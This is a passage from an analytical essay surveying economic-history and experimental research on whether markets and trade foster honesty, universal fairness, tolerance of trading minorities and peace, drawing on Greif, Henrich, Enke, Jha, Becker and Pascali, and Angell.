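Boycotts also give people a reason to avoid outsiders. An outsider cannot expect much future work from the group, so he has less to lose by cheating one of its members. A merchant may therefore refuse to employ him even without disliking him. In Greif's sample, only 2 per cent of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims cooperated widely in other matters. In Genoa, where merchants relied more on courts, non-Genoese carried or received at least 18 per cent of the money that merchants sent abroad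 through agents between 1155 and 1164. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts people and the other counts money, and the outsiders are defined differently. But the difference is what we would expect if courts helped people to trust outsiders.

Merchant guilds, associations of traders usually from a single town, made this exclusion formal. According to Milgrom and colleagues, guilds protected their members abroad and also protected local merchants from visitors who might cheat them and disappear. Trust within a guild depended on the value of membership, which was greater if outsiders could not trade on the same terms. Edwards and Ogilvie note that most medieval cities gave local merchants privileges over foreign ones, and they credit part of Champagne's success to the counts' refusal to do so. They also cite a case from 1294 in which the guild consuls of Siena were asked to prosecute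 a defaulting merchant and passed the request to the town's chief magistrate because he had more power. A guild could therefore exclude competitors even if it was not very effective as a court.

In Venice, merchants first widened access to government and later restricted it. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International trade and institutional change*, argue that growing long-distance trade enriched a broad group of merchants, who used their wealth to limit the power of the doge, the city's ruler. In 1032 they ended what had in effect become hereditary rule, and in 1172 they established a parliament. They also pressed for better contracts, such as the colleganza, under which an investor at home financed a travelling merchant and the two shared the profit. This let men without capital enter trade.

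Over time, a small group of families became extraordinarily rich. In the four decades or so after 1297, they made seats in parliament hereditary and shut others out of the most lucrative long-distance trade, a change historians call the Serrata, or closure. Puga and Trefler traced it through the names of 8,103 parliamentarians and their families' use of the colleganza. They conclude that trade changes who is rich and therefore who has power, which can make a city more open or less so. Newcomers were useful partners but also rivals for cargoes and offices, and the richest families became strong enough to keep them out. The case shows that trade can continue for centuries without preserving the political openness it once encouraged, though one city cannot establish how often this happens.

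### Whether merchants became more honest

All these arrangements could work on merchants who cared only about profit, and Greif's model assumes that all agents are equally prone to cheat, so it is hard to tell from the records whether anyone's values changed. For example, Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold another merchant's pepper at a low price, then sold his own for more and shared the gain, which the law did not require. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end a partnership smoothly. Khallūf may simply have thought sharing was fair.

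Greif treats values mostly as a cause of the institutions. He argues that the Maghribis found collective punishment natural because they shared the Muslim duty to put wrongs right and the Jewish idea that all Israel is responsible for one another. He thinks the Genoese had absorbed a more individualistic Christianity. Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that the Maghribis held more collectivist beliefs than European merchants. Greif replies that sixteenth-century Genoese merchants did not publicise cheating even when their courts were weak, so access to courts cannot explain the whole difference. But the two groups differed in religion, rulers and courts, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these causes. The "cultural beliefs" in his theory are also mainly expectations about what other people will do, and they last only while each person benefits from acting on them.

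The commercial letters offer little evidence of how these merchants treated people who could neither reward nor denounce them. Researchers have therefore turned to the later history of Indian Ocean ports and to present-day experiments on market exposure and fairness.

The few Maghribi disputes that reached a court suggest that incentives mattered a great deal. Greif observes that agents seem to have cheated when it was especially profitable. In one case, the trader Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods. The brother became an alchemist's student there and, as Greif reads the case, no longer saw his future in trade, so he had little reason to care what other merchants thought of him.

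## What market exposure and competition do to moral behaviour

Some researchers use anonymous games played for money to compare people who deal with strangers every day and people who seldom do. The people with more exposure to markets usually treat strangers better. Other researchers put people into a short contest and measure their behaviour during or after it, which is slightly worse on average as a result of the contest.

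### Living by markets

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in small-scale societies play two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything, so even a selfish proposer may offer a fair share. In the dictator game, the partner cannot refuse, which removes that incentive. Henrich's team published results from fifteen societies in 2001. In a second project, published in 2010, they measured market integration by the share of their food that people bought rather than produced themselves.

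*Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* sums up two projects covering 24 societies from Siberia to New Guinea. The more a society relied on markets, the more evenly its members tended to split money with a stranger. Neither the threat of punishment nor differences in income, wealth, education and community size accounted for this. Henrich and his colleagues conclude that people who often deal with strangers adopt fairness towards them as a norm of their own.

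According to *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, Tracer found only weak support for a link between market exposure and moral behaviour, while Ensminger found that market exposure predicted offers in both games. In one comparison, the most generous and trusting community was a rural American one, the only one in a fully market-oriented society. But it also differs from small-scale societies in schooling, law and much else.

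The link could also run the other way, as Montesquieu's rule allowed. Markets may grow where people are already fair, or fair-minded people may move towards markets. Migration is an unlikely explanation, because later work found the same link in 57 Ethiopian communities where customary land rights tie people to their land. But that work does not rule out that traders preferred to set up near fair-minded communities.

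Twenty-four societies are too few to separate many possible causes. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. The folklorist Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, and recorded which peoples told them. Enke measured the importance of markets by the share of 30 concepts related to trade and money, such as "profit", that appear in a people's tales. Enke also measured moral values by counting words. Prosociality, for example, is how much more often words such as "sharing" appear than words such as "selfish", and universalism is how much more often words such as "justice" and "tolerance" appear than words such as "family" and "obedience".

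The table shows the change in each moral measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the markets measure.

| Moral measure | Ordinary estimate | Range of instrumental-variable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | 0.29 | 0.45 to 1.03 |
| Trust | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.58 |
| Universalism | 0.40 | 1.32 to 1.80 |
| Moral emotions (guilt, shame, anger) | 0.44 | 0.84 to 1.16 |

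Enke's ordinary estimates compare societies on the same continent, but he also found the link between markets and universalism among peoples living less than 100 kilometres apart, where climate and history differ less. Tales that mention education more often are less universalist, so the markets measure is probably not just reflecting modernisation in general.

Enke also used two instruments for exposure to trade: whether a people lived near old trade routes, and whether its land bordered on different kinds of vegetation. The second matters because herders and farmers, for example, have more to exchange than two groups of farmers. Enke argues that people did not choose where to live according to their moral values. The estimates remain positive, although the one for trust is no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.22) when Enke compares only societies within the same modern country.

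The instrumental estimates for universalism call for caution because they are three to four times as large as the ordinary ones. Noise in the folklore data could explain some of the gap, since it weakens ordinary estimates more. But trade routes may also have changed morals by spreading religion. Enke took the distances to trade routes from a study of how trade helped to spread Islam, and found that peoples who believe in a moralising god score higher on all four moral measures. Caravans also carried stories, so tales about justice may have reached a people without changing how they behaved. Enke replies that each instrument gives similar results when used alone, so any such problem would have to affect both. This makes the religious explanation less likely, though varied land, the other instrument, may also have attracted travellers and preachers.

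A more basic problem is that counting words ignores their context, as Enke acknowledges. A tale about a merchant who betrays a friend for money would raise the scores for both markets and trust. The counts show what people told stories about, but we need a further assumption to conclude that they lived by the values they mentioned.

### Hunters and shop workers in Greenland

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) measured behaviour directly and compared people within the same villages. In Greenland some families live mainly by hunting, fishing and sharing the catch, while their neighbours work in shops, offices or fish factories and buy most of their food. The researchers invited 1,400 people, and 543 from 13 towns and settlements took part.

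Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning 10 kroner for a one and up to 60 for a six. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but honest reports should average 35 kroner. An earlier version of the study, in Agneman's *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (2020), describes three variants. Some participants heard nothing about the money they left unclaimed, some heard that it would go to another participant, and others that it would go to someone from their own town or settlement. The average reports were 39.0, 38.7 and 35.1 kroner respectively, so people cheated in the first two variants but not, on average, in the third.

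Only people outside the market economy changed their reports when a lie would hurt a fellow villager. Those who lived mainly on wild food reported 6.9 kroner less, and those who hunted, fished or worked on boats reported 10.5 kroner less. People in the market economy reported honestly in every variant. They were no kinder to their neighbours than the hunters were, but they treated strangers with the same honesty, as moral universalism requires.

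Comparing people within the same village rules out differences in local government or remoteness as explanations. But the researchers did not assign anyone to a job, so people who are comfortable with strangers may prefer to work in a shop, and Agneman's instrumental-variable estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. A hunter may also feel less obliged than an office worker to be honest with a university project, although Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco report that cultural identity and exposure to political institutions do not explain the result.

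### Short contests

In the best-known experiment on markets and morals, reported in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people a choice between ten euros and the life of a mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money, while 76 per cent of those who bargained in a market with several buyers and sellers were willing to let a mouse die for ten euros or less. Prices also fell as traders competed, which Falk and Szech interpreted as further moral erosion.

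The two situations differed in more than trading. The traders had ten rounds in which to make a deal, while the others chose once, so repetition alone may have worn down their reluctance. A trader could also think that somebody else would sell if he did not. The fall in prices is weak evidence that morals eroded, because sellers who undercut one another also lower the prices of ordinary goods. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, note that follow-up studies with other designs have raised doubts about the result's robustness and interpretation.

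Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) ran a large experiment with a varied sample of Germans, and most participants refused to make trades that would cause real harm to third parties. Many buyers' and sellers' decisions depended on what others did, so the same market could have produced more harm if people had expected most others to trade.

Huber and colleagues suspected that results differed partly because each team created competition and measured morality in its own way. They invited researchers to submit designs for an online experiment, received 95, and ran 45 chosen at random. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, and within each design to a competitive or a non-competitive version. They registered the analysis in advance and included every result, which prevented selective reporting.

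On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about −0.09 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. There was no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

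The results varied far more between designs than chance would produce. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, including the one with mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

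In 26 of the 45 designs, the moral choice affected who won the competition. In one of these, participants earned ten pence for each puzzle they reported solving, and those in the competitive version earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. A lie was worth more in that version, so extra lying would not show that anyone's values had changed. In other designs, the moral choice came after the contest. In one, participants positioned sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive version, and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the two approaches gave different results, though they had too few designs to detect a modest difference.

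Losing may affect honesty more than competing does. A researcher from one of the 45 teams describes the team's experiment in Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* Pairs of people competed at guessing numbers, and the team then tested their honesty. The losers became more dishonest (d = −0.34), while the winners did not change. The team had not planned this comparison, and nobody had repeated it when the article appeared, so it is a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a contest with one winner and many losers should increase dishonesty more than one with equal numbers of each.

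### Tournament pay in rich and poor countries

In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) compared two ways of paying people for the same job. In 2009 they hired 180 online workers, mostly from the United States and India, to type out passages from a Tagalog translation of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Half earned ten cents a paragraph. The others competed in groups of three, in which the most accurate typist earned 30 cents a paragraph and the other two earned nothing.

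The workers then answered a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Among those asked whether it was permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 47 per cent of workers on piece rates said yes, compared with 14 per cent of those in the tournament. When the question was about diverting the trolley with a lever, 83 per cent of each group said yes. Chen and Reinhart conclude that competition strengthened the deontological belief that some acts are wrong even if they produce a better outcome.

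The comparison is between two kinds of paid work, so it does not show what markets do to people who had no contact with them. A separate group who had typed only one paragraph approved of pushing the man about 23 per cent of the time. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the piece-rate workers, who approved more often than this group. Philosophers disagree about whether refusing to kill one person to save five is the better choice, so neither answer is a clear sign of moral progress.

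Chen and Reinhart report that the effect reverses in richer countries, but in their main regression it shrinks almost to nothing without clearly reversing. The coefficients imply that tournament pay lowered approval of killing one person to save five by roughly 30 percentage points at India's income level and by about 4 points at that of the United States. Americans and Indians also differ in ways other than income, and a sample of 180 people is small for such a comparison.

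The workers could also give ten cents of their pay to the Red Cross or Red Crescent, and 51 per cent of those on piece rates gave, compared with 41 per cent in the tournament. Within the tournament, 54 per cent of the winners gave, compared with 32 per cent of the losers. The number guessers showed a similar pattern, but the typists did not yet know who had won, so disappointment cannot explain the gap between them. Chen and Reinhart think the tournament made productive workers more generous. But the most accurate typists on piece rates also gave somewhat more than their less accurate colleagues, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two gaps.

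### Competition between firms

In most of these contests each person competes alone, but people who work for competing firms also have to cooperate with their colleagues. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele argue that competition between firms favours those whose workers make personal sacrifices that help the firm. They expected such workers to become more trusting, and measured trust with the survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

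In an American survey from 2004, workers in industries less dominated by large firms were more trusting. Changes in banking law provide better evidence than a single survey. From the 1970s, American states lifted restrictions on out-of-state banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and led to many more new firms. Trust had not been rising before the reforms, but about four years after a state's reform it began to rise by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year. However, easier credit may also have raised trust by making people more prosperous, independently of competition.

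Francois and colleagues used German data to follow individual workers. Workers tended to become more trusting after moving to a more competitive industry and less trusting after moving to a less competitive one. Those who stayed in the same industry hardly changed on average. Workers who moved to more competitive industries did not earn more, and had not already been growing more trusting, so higher pay or a change in outlook before the move is less likely to explain the result.

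The paper also reports an experiment in Paris. Players in pairs each received ten euros and could put any part of it into a common pool. The experimenters increased the pool by half and divided it equally, so a player got back 75 cents for each euro contributed. Players had a new partner in each of 19 rounds. The median contribution began at around two euros and fell below one.

In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another pair. If the other three players all contribute ten euros, a player who also contributes ten finishes with 15, while one who contributes nine finishes with only the euro they kept. The median contribution rose above six euros. Afterwards, 67 per cent of players in this version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 per cent in the version without competition.

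Players became more trusting after seeing large contributions, even when the rival pair made them and the players lost money as a result. Francois and colleagues infer that players were learning what other people are like, and were not just pleased to have earned more. But the players saw how people behave when generosity is profitable, and some may have attributed to good character what was really a response to the incentive. The experiment did not include selection, because no pair went out of business and no player could copy a more successful group's rules. Its results support the view that competition between groups can change conduct and beliefs through incentives and learning.

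### Why long exposure and short contests differ

Part of the difference may lie in the methods. Researchers can randomly assign people to a contest, but not to a lifetime of buying and selling. In Greenland, when a lie would not hurt a fellow villager, people outside the market economy reported die rolls worth between 3.6 and 7.8 kroner more than those reported by market participants. That gap is about 0.2 to 0.45 of the standard deviation of a fair die roll, several times the average effect of a contest. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who choose market work.

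The length of exposure also matters, because norms take time to learn. In the American states, trust did not begin to rise until years after the reforms. Chen and Reinhart compare their half-hour study to priming, in which a brief cue shifts people's answers, and do not know whether the effect would last once workers left the tournament. Such a short experiment can show how people respond to a prize, but not how years of competing would affect their values.

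The most important difference is probably how people gain. A shopkeeper needs strangers to come back, whereas a contestant gains when a rival does worse. Some experiments vary this directly with the investment game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the recipient decides how much to return. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014), acquaintances played this game. When they competed against members of their own group, they sent more money than without competition but were less trustworthy about returning it. Competition between groups also increased the amount they sent, without the same loss of trustworthiness.

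Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) found that when several people competed to invest with the same recipient, recipients became less trustworthy, especially towards partners from their own group. The researchers argue that recipients saw the money as a bid instead of a kindness, and so felt less need to repay it.

Competition among the recipients can have the opposite effect. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* describes experiments in which people competed to be trusted with money. Even a little information about their past conduct removed most of the cheating problem. These players were in much the same position as Smith's busy dealer.

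The same reasoning suggests that competition within a workplace could have different effects from competition between firms. Coworkers competing for a single promotion may gain by withholding help, even if their firm needs their cooperation to survive. The rise in trust that Francois and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that rivalry between coworkers makes them more trusting.

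## When trade protected minorities and when it exposed them

Players in the experiments could do little to harm a rival beyond winning the prize, but competitors in a real town could also loot his shop or drive him out. Minorities who lived by commerce have often faced this danger. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) asked why Muslim merchants lived fairly peacefully among Hindus in the ports of medieval India, whereas mobs repeatedly attacked the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe.

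### Attacking a rival and attacking a supplier

Jha's model divides a town's people into locals, who have most of their property and contacts there, and outsiders, whose contacts elsewhere make them more willing to leave. In each period, everyone chooses whether to stay, whether to produce something to trade, and whether to attack anyone they meet. Violence destroys wealth, but a strong attacker can take a victim's property and may frighten the victim into leaving.

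Suppose that a strong local can seize goods worth 5 from an outsider, who then leaves for good. If the outsider was a rival selling the same goods, the local faces less competition and earns 1 more in every later period. If the outsider supplied something the local needed, the local earns 1 less in every later period. Let d again be the weight a person gives the next period. A change of 1 in every later period is worth d/(1 − d), which is 9 when d is 0.9. Attacking the rival therefore yields 5 + 9 = 14, while attacking the supplier yields 5 − 9 = −4. These figures are invented and ignore the risk of losing the fight, but they show why the same man might rob a rival and protect a supplier.

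Attacking a weak local who sells the same goods is less attractive than attacking an outsider, because the local has nowhere better to go and will probably stay and keep competing. Jha uses this difference to explain why economic rivalry so often leads to violence between ethnic groups instead of between rich and poor.

Being useful does not always protect a minority. If locals can learn its trade, its members become rivals instead of suppliers. Jha gives the example of Spain, where rulers had depended on Jews for administrative work. Jews who had converted to Christianity could do the same work, which helped bring about the expulsion of the Jews in 1492. People could face a similar problem if AI agents no longer needed them as partners. A minority is also in danger if its usefulness comes from land or machines, because an attacker can keep these after the owners have fled, whereas he cannot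 steal a network of overseas contacts.

A minority may become too rich for its own safety even if nobody can copy or seize its advantage. If the supplier in the example has goods worth 12, an attacker who seizes them and loses trade worth 9 gains 3. An attack can also be profitable in a crisis, when people care less about the future. If d falls to 0.5, the lost trade is worth only 1, so seizing goods worth 5 gains the attacker 4. Jha therefore adds that lasting peace also requires the majority to receive a share of the gains from trade without using violence, for example through lower prices, taxes or gifts to the town.

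### The medieval ports of South Asia

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims trading across the Indian Ocean met all these conditions. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the largest textile market in the world, and only Muslims could safely go there. Hindus could copy Muslim trade on land by dividing a long route into short stages, but they could not divide most sea routes this way. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could follow the pilgrims into trade. Muslim merchants therefore had to compete with one another, which improved the terms they offered to Hindus and helped to protect the Muslim minority from the Hindu majority.

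Zayn al-Din al-Malibari, a Muslim cleric writing in 1528, thought it remarkable that Hindu chieftains on the Malabar coast treated Muslims so well when Muslims were less than a tenth of the population. He linked this to the trade Muslims brought. Farther north, the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath in 1026 and killed a great many of its inhabitants. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the port next to it.

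By the early eighteenth century, European competition had ended Muslim dominance of this trade, so Jha could test whether the peace outlasted that dominance. Between 1850 and 1950, the medieval ports had about one-fifth as many Hindu-Muslim riots as similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any riot. Between 1950 and 1995, they had about half as many riots as similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which people usually associate with more violence.

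Muslim merchants may have chosen towns where people were already peaceful. To address this, Jha used natural harbours as an instrument. Monsoon storms forced medieval ships to shelter in inlets, and an inlet is unlikely to have attracted an especially peaceful population. About 81 per cent of the medieval ports had an inlet, but inlets do not predict where ports were in 1907. The instrumental estimates all point towards fewer riots, but many are imprecise. Only one of the six estimates of whether a town had any riot is significant even at the 10 per cent level.

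Something about the coast may explain part of the difference in riots between medieval ports and other towns. Between 1850 and 1950, six of the 59 medieval ports (10 per cent) had a riot, as did nine of the 53 towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports (17 per cent). Among all the towns that were not medieval ports, the share was 42 per cent. A gap remains, though, when Jha compares only towns within 100 kilometres of the sea and allows for other differences between them.

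Other comparisons help show what kind of trade mattered. By 1901, silt had closed 13 of the medieval ports to overseas shipping, but they remained about as peaceful as the rest, so continuing trade cannot be the main reason they were peaceful. Jha also looked at towns that were overseas ports in 1907, when Muslims no longer had a special advantage at sea. These towns had no fewer riots than others, as expected if the theory is right. Towns on medieval inland routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim trade, were more likely to have riots. Riots were about twice as common in towns with a Mughal mint, where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for the patronage of the powerful.

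This pattern fits complementarity better than it fits a general softening effect of commerce. But Jha compares places, so Kelly's warning about neighbouring towns applies, and 13 silted ports are a small sample.

### How the peace outlasted the trade

Jha's explanation is that people in the ports had good reason to build institutions that would keep the peace in a crisis, and that these institutions outlasted the trade. His most detailed example is the Bohras, a community of Gujarati traders whose ancestors converted from Hinduism to Ismaili Islam in the eleventh century. Their religious leader can decide what work they do. One Bohra recalled that his brother in Mombasa wanted to sell food instead of hardware, but the leader told him to stay in hardware. Bohras often choose trades that caste Hindus avoid, and they pay for clinics and disaster relief that also benefit people outside the community.

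For a long time the Bohras had their headquarters in the port of Surat. Ahmadabad is less than 140 miles away and has a similar share of Muslims, but it grew up as a political capital, where Hindu and Muslim artisans depended on the same patrons. Residents of its old city lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence that killed more than 324 people. Surat had some violence too, but much less.

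The contrast between ports and other towns also appears in a 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households. Muslims in districts governed from a medieval port were seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to report a lot of local conflict. They were also about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours, while Muslims elsewhere were poorer than theirs. In the port districts, Muslims made up about 18 per cent of the population but nearly 40 per cent of small traders, so Hindus and Muslims there may still depend on each other. If so, the peace is weaker evidence that trade changed anyone's values.

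Local institutions seem to have mattered most where rulers had little reason to protect Muslims. Medieval ports that had spent a century less under Muslim rule before 1707 were about eight percentage points less likely to have riots between 1850 and 1950. Jha infers that merchants who could not rely on a friendly ruler worked harder to gain their neighbours' goodwill.

Some of these institutions kept the peace by limiting what people could do. Craftsmen often trained apprentices only from their own group, and in some ports Hindus cast out members of their community who sailed offshore. Such rules prevented the two groups from becoming rivals, but they were very different from the moral universalism that Enke and others looked for in market societies. The peace also didn't last everywhere, and by 1995 most of the medieval ports had experienced at least one riot.

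### German towns after the Black Death

Hatred can also outlast the conditions in which it began. When the plague reached Germany in the mid-fourteenth century, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars. People attacked Jews in 235 of these towns in 1348–50.

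Almost six centuries later, towns that had a medieval pogrom were more antisemitic than those that had not. In the 1920s there were pogroms in 8.2 per cent of the first group and 1.1 per cent of the second. The ratio between these rates is uncertain because they represent 19 towns and one town, but other measures show the same pattern. In 1928 the Nazi Party averaged 4.0 per cent of the vote in towns with a medieval pogrom and 2.7 per cent in the rest. In 1938 attackers damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94 per cent of the first group and 79 per cent of the second. Voigtländer and Voth found similar differences when they matched towns that were typically about 20 miles apart, which makes broad regional trends a less likely explanation.

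Economic rivalry can hardly have sustained this hostility throughout, because Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. Local customs may have kept the hatred alive in the meantime. In the Bavarian town of Deggendorf, people celebrated a 1337 massacre of Jews every year until 1968.

Medieval antisemitism barely predicted modern antisemitism in towns of the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns in northern Europe. It was also a weaker predictor in southern towns with features that favoured trade, such as a market charter or a navigable river, and in towns that grew quickly after 1750. Voigtländer and Voth doubt that commerce taught people tolerance, because the southern trading towns were about as antisemitic on average as other southern towns.

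Migration is another possible explanation. Towns grew fast because people moved there, and the newcomers had not learned the local traditions. Before 1820, few people moved to a typical small German town, so most of its residents in later centuries were probably descended from people who had lived there during the plague. If migration is the explanation, trade weakened old hatreds mainly by changing who lived in a town, and less by changing the minds of those already there.

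### When Christians began to compete with Jewish lenders

The Reformation is a more direct test of what happens when a minority loses its special role. Becker and Pascali explain in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (2018) that the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but from 1215 in effect allowed Jews to do so at moderate rates. Jews were also more literate than their neighbours. In a reference work on German Jewish communities between 1350 and 1519, 71 per cent of the occupations listed were in moneylending or insurance. Some Christians also lent money, often by disguising the interest, but Jews were the main lenders.

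After 1517 this changed in the areas that became Protestant. In his religious writing, Luther opposed charging interest, but he accepted it in practice, and Calvin defended it. Protestants also promoted schooling, which prepared more Christians for skilled work such as lending. The ban remained in force in Catholic areas, so borrowers there still needed Jewish lenders.

Becker and Pascali recorded killings and expulsions of Jews in 1,298 cities in each century from 1300 to 1700. They compared the change in Protestant cities after the Reformation with the change in Catholic ones, which controls for any lasting difference between the two groups. The chance that a city had a pogrom in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The average across all cities and centuries was 13 per cent. Persecution was declining overall, so the relative rise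 mostly reflects a smaller decline in Protestant cities, although pogroms there did become more common in the sixteenth century.

The shift occurred mainly in cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation, and was especially large where trade had also dominated the economy. In such cities, the share with a pogrom in a given century rose from about 30 per cent to 40 per cent if they became Protestant and fell from about 40 per cent to 10 per cent if they stayed Catholic. Protestant and Catholic cities with no record of earlier Jewish lending changed in much the same way. Becker and Pascali followed the same cities over time and found no sign that the two groups were already diverging, so their evidence is stronger than a comparison of places at a single date.

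Luther's own hostility to Jews may have been part of the cause. In 1543 he urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews. Calvin was less openly hostile to Jews and more favourable to lending at interest, so the shift should be larger in Lutheran areas if preaching mattered most, and larger in Calvinist areas if competition did. It was generally larger under Calvinist rulers, though the difference is rarely statistically significant. Becker and Pascali also concede that Luther's readers may have directed their anger at cities where Jews lent money, which would look much like an effect of competition.

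Their explanation has another gap, because they cannot measure competition between lenders in the decades after the Reformation. The closest evidence is the Prussian occupational census of 1882, which shows that Jews had a smaller share of banking and finance in Protestant counties. Either Protestant competitors or three centuries of persecution could have caused this.

Even before the Reformation, in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, pogroms were more common in cities with Jewish lenders than in cities without them. Becker and Pascali point out that the cities with lenders were larger and had bigger Jewish communities, while many of the others had no Jews. Rulers also sold protection to Jews through special taxes, and they sometimes expelled a community and then invited it back a few years later. Lenders differ from other suppliers because a customer who cannot repay a loan may gain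 if the lender dies or flees, even though people who hope to borrow in the future need the lender.

### Middlemen in the Russian Empire

Debt may help explain why mobs attacked Jewish middlemen in the Russian Empire, although their neighbours depended on them. In a 2017 paper, the economists Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied pogroms between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the empire confined most Jews. According to Becker and Pascali's summary of the paper, crop failures led to pogroms only when they coincided with political turmoil, and the violence then occurred in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade.

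Jha's model suggests a reason for this combination. After a bad harvest, a peasant has more to gain from escaping his debts, but in a stable country he will still need credit and a buyer for his grain the following year. If political turmoil makes him doubt that he will deal with the same middleman again, he has less future trade to lose by attacking him. Turmoil may also have weakened the police or encouraged officials to ignore attacks, which would produce the same pattern.

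The Russian pogroms show that minorities could be in danger from their trading partners as well as their competitors. Jewish middlemen supplied what peasants lacked, and this seems to have protected them through ordinary crop failures, but not when crop failures coincided with political breakdown. Trading partners were safer than competitors as long as people expected to keep needing them.

Jews in Germany and Muslims in the Indian ports both lost their special position, but with different results. Jewish lenders owed much of their advantage to a religious ban that Protestants could relax within a generation. They also owed much of their security to rulers who could withdraw it. Muslims in the Indian ports kept their advantage for centuries, which gave Hindus and Muslims there time to build institutions of their own. This contrast is only suggestive, since the two regions also differed in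 religion, government and much else.

Jha sees a similar contrast among more recent minorities. Chinese traders in Indonesia and South Asian traders in Kenya relied on family and community networks closed to others, so a few people received much of the profit. Many bought protection from local rulers, who then had a reason to allow an occasional pogrom to show that the protection was worth paying for. Ismaili traders in East Africa, many of whom trace their families to the medieval Indian ports, refused to pay political bribes and funded local public goods instead. According to Jha, they have enjoyed unusual tolerance there.

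## Whether trade made war rarer

A government deciding whether to attack a neighbour faces much the same calculation as the people in Jha's towns. War interrupts trade, so a state that gains more from trade has more to lose by fighting. Suppose a country could seize territory worth 20 after paying for the war, but would lose trade worth 3 in every later year. If its leaders give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, the weights add up to 9, so the lost trade is worth 3 × 9 = 27, more than the territory. Wright relied on this mechanism when he joked about not bombing the people who built his car. The mechanism works only if war destroys trade, and European trading companies often fought to gain trade.

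### Norman Angell and 1914

Norman Angell, the most famous writer on the subject, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a modern conqueror could not profit from victory. Confiscating property would destroy the credit and contracts that gave it value and hurt the conqueror's own banks, while leaving it with its owners would gain him nothing. Angell claimed that no individual German gained any property when Germany annexed Alsace. He also noted that investors paid 96 for Belgium's 3 per cent bonds and only 82 for Germany's, so a powerful army did not seem to improve a country's credit.

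Angell's biographer Martin Ceadel thinks Angell was unwise to add a second argument, that new territory brings a country no benefit because wealth belongs to individuals (*Angell, Ralph Norman*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). If that were true, a country would also lose nothing by surrendering territory and would have little reason to defend itself. Angell's conservative backers, who wanted a strong navy, could hardly accept that conclusion.

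Angell wrote in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits", though many people remember him for predicting that war had become impossible. *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) quotes a letter of March 1913 in which he called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". It also repeats a remark attributed to him in 1914, that there would never be another war between European powers. Ceadel found notable inconsistency throughout Angell's career, so Angell may have said both.

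Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914 and still went to war, so heavy trade is not enough by itself to prevent war. But we cannot infer from one war how many others trade prevented. Angell had a good case that conquest was futile. In *The Fruits of Victory* (1921), he described how the Allies damaged Germany's economy so badly that they had to lend it money for their own sake. He admitted that he had expected self-interest to restrain the victors.

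This admission is a problem for the theory that trade deters war, since it means governments may ignore large and foreseeable losses. Angell wrote in 1921 that men never go to war from a cold calculation of profit. He thought economic arguments mattered because people used economic need to justify conquest, and might stop supporting it if they learned the need was imaginary. On this view, trade can prevent war only if people understand how much they depend on it.

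### Homicide and war

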